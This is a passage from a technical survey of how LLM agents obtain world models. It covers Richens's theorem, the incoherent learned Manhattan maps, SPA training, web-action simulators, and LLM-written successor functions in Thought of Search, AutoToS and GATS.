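- For each goal, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent.

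Let $P$ be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another. Someone who can observe only the agent's choices can then calculate an estimate $\hat P$ with an error of at most

$$|\hat P-P|\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $P=0.5$ and $\delta=0.1$, the error is at most 0.11 if the agent can handle goals with 50 sub-goals, and at most 0.024 if it can handle 1,000. If the outcome of an action is certain, as in Blocksworld, $P(1-P)$ is zero and the estimate is exact.

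The method gives the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose an action leads to a certain state 70% of the time, and the agent will try it ten times. It can aim to reach the state at most $r$ times or more than $r$ times. The chance of reaching it at most six times is 35%, so a perfect agent chooses "more than six". The chance of at most seven is 62%, so it chooses "at most seven". The switch at seven shows that the probability is about 0.7, without anyone having to ask the agent for it.

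Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the last assumption. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agent learned to handle longer goals.

An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action provably doesn't need a world model. It can always choose correctly without its choices revealing any of the probabilities of different outcomes.

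Richens and colleagues point out that the theorem shows that the information is present in the agent's choices, but not that the agent uses it to plan. The theorem also assumes that nothing about the state is hidden, which excludes ALFWorld and most websites. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), addresses that restriction. Khetarpal and colleagues, who include Richens, prove a related result for partial world models, which cover only the actions that are possible in each state.

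The main difficulty in applying the theorem to a frozen model inside a search is that the "agent" is the whole system. Breadth-first search with exact Blocksworld rules can reach any reachable goal, so it meets the theorem's conditions, and its world model is the program's list of rules. If a language model and a scaffold together reached every goal on the crowded table, the two-stack rule would have to be somewhere in the system, but the theorem doesn't determine whether it is in the weights, the prompt, saved notes or the program.

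### Accurate predictions without a coherent map

A model can predict well without a consistent picture of the world. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks like those used in language models on routes through Manhattan between the start and end points of real taxi rides. Each route was a series of directions such as "east" or "north", and the networks never saw a map.

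The networks did very well by the usual measures. Almost 100% of the next turns they predicted were legal, and the one trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path for 97% of new trips.

Vafa and colleagues use a variant of Connect Four to show why checking for legal next steps is a weak test. Players drop disks into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 disks, until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random uses no information about the board, but its move is legal in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

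They therefore added two stricter tests. If two routes heading for the same destination have reached the same intersection, the model should allow the same continuations after both. If two routes have reached different places, the model should allow a continuation that is possible from only one of them after that route but not the other. The network trained on shortest routes passed the first test only 10% of the time. The street maps they reconstructed from the networks' routes contained streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets.

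This incoherence made the network bad at handling detours, which the team simulated by sometimes replacing its chosen turn with another legal one. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%, and with a 10% chance it fell below 10%. A network trained on random walks through the city passed the first test only half the time, but it completed 74% of its routes even with a 75% chance of a detour at each turn.

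The taxi networks are not counterexamples to the theorem by Richens and colleagues, because a taxi destination is a single sub-goal and the theorem gives no useful guarantee about an agent that can handle only one. The detours also show that the networks were not generally capable, since they often failed from intersections off the shortest route.

Tree search constantly creates detours, because the exploration term in Monte Carlo tree search sends the program to actions that the model rates as unlikely, and these lead to states that sensible behaviour seldom reaches. A frozen model can therefore look accurate on ordinary sequences of actions and still predict wrongly during a search. The advantage of random walks as training data is consistent with the finding in *From Word to World* that training on records from varied agents produces better simulators.

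The stricter tests also have a weakness, which is that they depend on a threshold. A language model gives every continuation some probability, so the researchers have to choose a level, usually 1%, below which they treat a continuation as forbidden. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) criticizes this dependence and proposes a test that doesn't need a threshold.

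Vafa and colleagues also tried their method on general language models, using puzzles about how three people are seated. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues for a single answer. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it usually accepted different further clues after one set than after the other. It scored 21% on this test, and the best of the eight models scored 53%. Newer models may do better.

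In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) later tested whether a model that predicts well has learned the laws behind what it predicts. They trained a network with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, even in systems it had not seen. They then fine-tuned it on a small number of examples to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which a model that had learned Newton's law should pick up easily.

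The predicted forces were inaccurate. A program that searched for the formula that best described them found a different meaningless formula for each of five samples of solar systems. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

The networks in the study also did worse than expected with Othello, although they usually predicted legal moves. After further training to output the board, they often got some squares wrong, but the wrong board allowed the same legal moves as the right one. They had learned enough about the position to continue a game, but not necessarily what was on every square.

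A search that needed only the planets' next positions could use the orbit network as its transition model. If the search also had to consider an action missing from the training data, such as pushing a planet off its course, the network's accuracy on ordinary orbits would be weak evidence that it could predict the result.

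## Giving an agent a trained or programmed model of its environment

A search that uses a frozen model to predict the results of actions inherits that model's mistakes about the environment. Developers can avoid some of these mistakes by training a model on what really happens after each action, or by having a model write the environment's rules as a program that ordinary search software runs. Both methods have beaten search over a frozen model in some tests. But training requires accurate records of the environment, and the second method works only where the rules can be written down.

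### Learning to predict before learning to win

Reinforcement learning usually rewards an agent for winning, not for knowing what its actions do. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, trained small language models this way on Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets), FrozenLake (crossing a grid without falling into a hole) and small Sudokus. On Sokoban, training raised the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5's success rate on a single attempt from 16.3% to 25.6%. But the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeded fell from 47.3% to 34.0%, so the model had become better at one way of playing and worse at finding others. In ALFWorld and WebShop, whose text looks more like ordinary writing, both measures rose.

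Their remedy, SPA (Self-Experience Agent), works as follows:

1. A program adds the coordinates of the player, boxes and targets to the grid of symbols, which the model otherwise finds hard to read.
2. The untrained model plays. At each turn it describes the current state, predicts the next one and chooses an action.
3. The program replaces the descriptions and predictions with the true states from the simulator, and the team fine-tunes the model on the corrected records.
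4. Ordinary reinforcement learning then rewards the model for winning.

The table shows the success rate of the same Qwen model with a single attempt.

| Training | Sokoban (%) | FrozenLake (%) | Sudoku (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3 | 17.2 | 1.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 25.6 | 22.1 | 0.0 |
| The same, with coordinates | 52.7 | 27.6 | 39.1 |
| The same, with coordinates and a reward for correct predictions | 44.5 | 37.7 | 0.0 |
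| SPA | 59.8 | 70.9 | 59.6 |

The paper's main result on Sokoban is a rise from 25.6% to 59.8%, but most of that gain came from the coordinates. The prediction stage added 7 points on Sokoban, 43 on FrozenLake and about 20 on Sudoku. Each figure comes from a single run, so the 7 points alone would be weak evidence, but the stage helped all four small models on all three puzzles.

On Sokoban, the fine-tuning stage gave no benefit when the team hid the true states and left only the plans and actions. When they kept the model's own guesses instead of the true states, success fell to 39.2%, worse than skipping the stage. The stage therefore needed correct states from the simulator, which many real environments don't provide.

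Records of random play also gave poor results, at 20.2%. This seems to conflict with the Manhattan experiment, where random walks produced a more coherent map than sensible routes did. However, the team also replaced the model's reasoning with one fixed sentence, which may partly explain the poor results here.

SPA improves play without producing a reliable simulator. In one analysis, the share of next states predicted correctly rose from 31.9% to 46.6% during reinforcement learning, which would be far too low for a search that chains predictions. Chen and colleagues therefore use the training to give reinforcement learning a better starting point, not to build a model to search over. The agent's learning was also specific to one game. After training on Sokoban, it solved 15.9% of FrozenLake problems, slightly fewer than the untrained model.

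### Predicting the effect of a click

A web agent that uses tree search without a world model has to click to see the result, which is a problem when the click can't be undone. With a world model, the agent can compare the predicted results of different clicks before choosing one.

Li and colleagues' survey describes two ways to give an agent a model of its environment. WebDreamer, by Gu and colleagues (2025), prompts a frozen GPT-4o to describe the page that each candidate action would lead to, then scores the descriptions. Chae and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model on recorded web transitions. A program turned each pair of pages into a short description of what had changed, and the model learned to predict that description. If an agent has to find the cheapest kettle in an online shop, the model might predict that clicking "sort by price" will put the cheapest item first, and a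 separate value function would score that result against the goal. The trained system performed about as well as tree-search agents at a substantially lower cost.

Both methods look only a short way ahead. WebDreamer got worse as it simulated more steps, and its designers suggested training smaller specialized models instead. Another system retrieves tutorials to help a model simulate desktop software, and the simulations were useful for at most three steps.

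A predicted shop page can also match the real one almost word for word but omit the product the agent needs. It will then score highly for similar wording, but the agent will still make the wrong choice. The training method BehR (2026) therefore shows a frozen agent both the predicted page and the real one, and rewards the world model when the agent's next action is about equally likely after each. Training this way left single-step accuracy unchanged but made whole tasks in the simulation match the real ones much better.

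The same models can act as a safety check. The agent proposes an action, the world model predicts the result, and the agent goes ahead only if the predicted result looks successful. Li and colleagues report that this check improved success on web tasks and prevented catastrophic actions. The check might stop the agent that was about to email five prices to one client, but only if the world model had learned what sending an email does.

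Developers can also train agents inside a simulated website. DreamGym (2026) did this without any access to real sites and improved results on WebArena-Lite, a smaller version of WebArena. The survey calls the main failure hallucination drift. As the agent improves, it reaches pages unlike any in the simulator's training data, and the simulator's replies stop resembling a real site's. Some developers reduce this by keeping the simulated site's data in a real database, so that a deleted order stays deleted.

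Meta's Code World Model (2025) applies the idea to software. Meta trained the 32-billion-weight model on 5 trillion tokens, including records of running programs, such as the Python interpreter's outputs. Given a program and its input, the model predicts what the program will print, what value it will return and whether it will stop. Computers can easily generate the training records by running code, but the method doesn't extend to things a computer can't run. Running a short program is also usually easier and safer than predicting its output. Prediction is more useful when running the code is slow. One system in the survey predicts test reports for several candidate patches and uses them to choose which patch to run through the slow real tests.

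### Predictions inside the agent's own reasoning

SPA removes its separate prediction objective before reinforcement learning begins. Other methods train the agent to write predictions as part of its reasoning whenever it acts, so it doesn't need a second model. In *Internalizing the Future*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried this with a model of 2 billion weights on questions that require a search engine and on competition math.

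They started with 200 billion tokens of agent runs. At random points in each run, they inserted a short summary of what happened later and an estimate of the chance of success. After training on this text, the model learned to write such a forecast in a fixed format before acting. Reinforcement learning then rewarded forecasts whose key words appeared later in the run, and confidence estimates that turned out to be accurate:

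$$R=I-(q-I)^2$$

Here $q$ is the stated chance of success, and $I$ is 1 if the final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. An agent that states 80% scores 0.96 if it succeeds and −0.64 if it fails. An agent that states 30% and fails scores only −0.09, so overconfidence lowers the score.

All the versions below had reinforcement learning at the end.

| Training before reinforcement learning | Search questions (%) | AIME math (%) |
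|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent runs | 46.1 | 28.0 |
| Ordinary runs, then the forecast format | 47.0 | 28.0 |
| A rival method of training on predictions | 48.4 | 28.6 |
| Runs with forecasts inserted, but the agent writes none | 45.2 | 27.8 |
| Full method | 50.6 | 29.5 |

The full method beat the rival by 2.2 points on search questions and by less than one point on math, which are small gains for such a large training run. The inserted forecasts didn't help unless the agent also wrote its own. Before reinforcement learning, teaching the format to a model without the special training lowered its score on search questions from 38.2% to 37.4%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the model learning to imitate how a forecast looks without being able to make one.

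The math results, like RAP's, provide little evidence about learning an environment, because math problems have no environment outside the text. On search questions, the model has to predict what a search engine might return, but a search engine still behaves more simply than a website that stores orders and accounts.

Math does allow a direct comparison between training and search over a frozen model. *Deliberate Reasoning in Language Models as Structure-Aware Planning* (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 with 8 billion weights to plan and predict the next state of a solution. Its method solved 92.6% of GSM8K problems, compared with 86.2% for RAP and 83.0% for Tree of Thoughts, and used about two thirds as much computation as RAP. The fine-tuned model solved only 80.1% without planning, so the method needed both the training and the search. A vote among 32 ordinary chains of thought solved 87.3% with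 less than a third of RAP's computation, so neither search over the frozen model was worth running here.

### Thought of Search: writing the rules once

A language model can write a program that computes transitions instead of predicting thousands of them one at a time. In *Thought of Search* (2024), Katz and colleagues asked GPT-4 for two short Python functions for each type of problem. The successor function takes a state and returns every state that one action can lead to, and the goal test checks whether a state is a solution. Breadth-first or depth-first search then solves every problem of that type without calling the model again.

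For the Game of 24, the team described the rules in plain English and defined a state as a list of up to four numbers. GPT-4 wrote a function that takes each pair of numbers, applies the four operations and returns the resulting shorter lists. A person who understood the game checked the code and reported any mistakes to GPT-4.

The two main properties to check are soundness and completeness. Let $N(s)$ be the set of states that one legal action can really reach from $s$. A successor function is sound if it returns nothing outside this set, and complete if it returns everything in it:

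$$\text{sound: } \mathrm{succ}(s)\subseteq N(s)\qquad\text{complete: } \mathrm{succ}(s)\supseteq N(s)$$

Combining 6 and 4 can legally give 10, 24, 2, −2, 1.5 or 2/3. A function that returns 11 is unsound, and one that omits 24 is incomplete. A goal test is sound if it never accepts a wrong state, such as 24 with an unused 1, and complete if it accepts every right one.

If both functions are sound, every solution the search returns is valid. If they are also complete, breadth-first search on a finite problem will either find a solution or prove that none exists. Tree of Thoughts and RAP offer neither guarantee.

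Katz and colleagues repeated the procedure five times for each of four tasks. The resulting programs solved every problem in every repetition.

| Task | Problems | Calls to GPT-4, average | Time for all problems (seconds) | Estimated calls, Tree of Thoughts | Estimated calls, RAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 1,362 | 2.2 | 1.9 to 6.8 | 102,000 | 245,000 |
| Crosswords | 20 | 3.8 | 5.5 to 346 | 5,000 | 12,000 |
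| Blocksworld | 502 | 3.8 | 0.6 to 9.7 | 201,000 | 482,000 |
| PrOntoQA | 4,000 | 2.6 | 2.2 to 2.5 | 600,000 | 1,440,000 |

The figures for the rival methods were calculated from assumed settings rather than measured, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of thousands to change the conclusion. The crossword comparison is also unfair because the program received ten possible answers for each clue, always including the right one, whereas Tree of Thoughts had to come up with the words itself. The hard part of that task was knowing that words like "agend" exist, and a successor function doesn't provide that knowledge.

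The printed code for the Game of 24 shows how a check can miss small errors. Its successor function returns only the positive difference of two numbers, so it never produces −2 from 6 and 4 and is incomplete by the strict definition. The omission is harmless here because any solution that passes through a negative number has a counterpart that uses only positive ones.

The goal test has a more serious flaw, since it requires the last number to equal 24 exactly. The numbers 3, 3, 8 and 8 have the solution 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3), but a computer rounds 8 ÷ 3 and arrives at 23.99999999999999, so the program would report that the game has no solution. In the experiment, the search reported one of the 1,362 games as unsolvable. Katz and colleagues accepted this as correct, but rounding may have hidden a solution.

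### Replacing the person with tests

AutoToS automates the checking. Cao, Katz and colleagues, in *Automating Thought of Search* (2026), replaced the human reviewer with a program that tests the code and sends each failure back to the model:

1. The model writes the two functions.
2. The program runs the goal test on a few states with known answers.
3. It runs a breadth-first search on a few example problems. It reports an error if a function takes longer than a second, changes the state it received or produces an obviously impossible state. In the Game of 24, for instance, every new state must have exactly one number fewer than the last.
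4. It checks that the successor function returns some successors that are known to be legal.

People still write the tests, but they need to understand only the problem, not the code. With GPT-4o, the method averaged 2.0 to 5.8 calls per task, about as many as human feedback did. It solved every problem in four of the five tasks and 93% in Sokoban.

The check for impossible states in the third step is optional, but it often decided the result for Sokoban, where it only confirms that no two objects share a square. The table shows the average share of 11 Sokoban problems that the final programs solved.

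| Model | Without the check (%) | With the check (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 97 |
| GPT-4o | 76 | 93 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 20 | 96 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion weights | 0 | 82 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion weights | 95 | 73 |

The drop in the last row is probably chance, because each average covers at most five programs and one bad program can lower it by 20 points.

Without the check, the smaller Llama model failed because its first program treated any square without a wall as free, even if a box stood on it, so the player could push boxes into each other. The prompt had stated that a free square must not contain a box. The program passed every other test but solved none of the problems.

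Several models made a similar mistake in Blocksworld. Their code for unstacking a block didn't check that the hand was empty, so the new block replaced any block already in the hand, which vanished from the state. Plans that never triggered the error still worked.

Cao and colleagues acknowledge that passing the tests doesn't prove that a program is sound or complete, so they also checked every solution with separate software. That check catches invalid plans, but it can't show whether an incomplete program missed a valid one.

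### Game rules and layered models

Lehrach and colleagues (2025) applied the same division of labour to games. A language model translates a game's written rules into Python, and Monte Carlo tree search uses that program to choose moves. According to Li and colleagues, the system matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on most of the games tested. Lehrach and colleagues call these programs code world models. They are unrelated to Meta's Code World Model, which is a neural network that predicts what code will do.

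The language model's knowledge of strategy hardly matters in this design, because the search does the planning. This fits the Connect Four result, where strong language models knew the rules but still lost to Monte Carlo tree search.

Many environments have some known rules and some unknown ones. Williams and Nowicki (2026), in *GATS*, propose a world model with three layers for this case. The planner first looks for a written rule for the action. If there is none, it uses the action's most common effect in past records. If the records don't cover the action, it asks a language model and saves the answer for next time. The planner also lowers the value of a predicted state $s'$ when the prediction is uncertain:

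$$v=p\,V(s')-\lambda(1-p)$$

Here $p$ is the confidence in the prediction, $V(s')$ is higher for states nearer the goal, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for uncertainty. A state two steps from the goal has $V=3.33$. If a written rule predicts that state, $p$ is 1 and the value stays at 3.33. If a language model predicts it, $p$ is 0.5, and with $\lambda=1$ the value falls to 1.17.

GATS solved all 100 synthetic planning tasks without calling a language model while planning. LATS solved 92% with 37 calls per task, and ReAct solved 64%. But the tasks came with complete rules for every action, so the first layer made every prediction and the other two were not used. Williams and Nowicki concede that this favoured GATS, since the rival methods had to infer what each action did. They estimate that written rules would cover about 60% of predictions in an open environment, but did not test one.

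In a further test, GATS also succeeded every time without the written rules, after the team filled the second layer with records of the same actions. That layer counts the effects of each action but ignores the state, a weakness the test didn't expose. On the crowded Blocksworld table, "put down" would usually have worked while there was room. After ten records of the action, the layer would predict with full confidence that block C can go on a table that is already full.

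### Errors that give no warning

Li and colleagues recommend a program when the transitions are fixed and can be written as code, as with game rules or many software tools. Otherwise they prefer a trained model if there are enough records to train it, and a prompted model if there are not. LLM-MCTS combined two of these options, using a frozen model to estimate where objects were and written rules to predict the effects of actions.

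The three options also differ in how much work they need before and during search. A frozen model needs no preparation but must predict every step of every search. A trained model needs records and training first, and must still run for every prediction. A program takes a few model calls and some checking to produce, after which each transition needs almost no computation. This saving matters most in large problems, though breadth-first search becomes too slow there and needs some way to decide which states to try first.

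All three can be wrong without any sign of it. If nobody mentions the two-stack limit on the crowded table, a model fine-tuned on an ordinary table will probably make the same mistake as a frozen one, perhaps with more confidence. A program written from the textbook rules will make it every time, and a search on that program can return a plan with a proof of correctness that holds only under those rules.

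The mistake is easier to fix in a program. Once someone knows about the limit, they can add one condition to the successor function, which corrects every later plan, and confirm the fix with a test. A trained model needs new records that include full tables, and its developers then have to check that its other predictions are still correct. A prompt is as easy to edit as a program, but the language model may not apply the new rule every time.

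However, someone first has to notice the mistake, and *Thought of Search* and AutoToS rely on people's descriptions, reviews and tests for that. Some of the ARC-AGI-3 scaffolds instead checked the model's written rules against what had happened in the environment. On the crowded table, such an agent would find the error as soon as it tried to put C down and failed.
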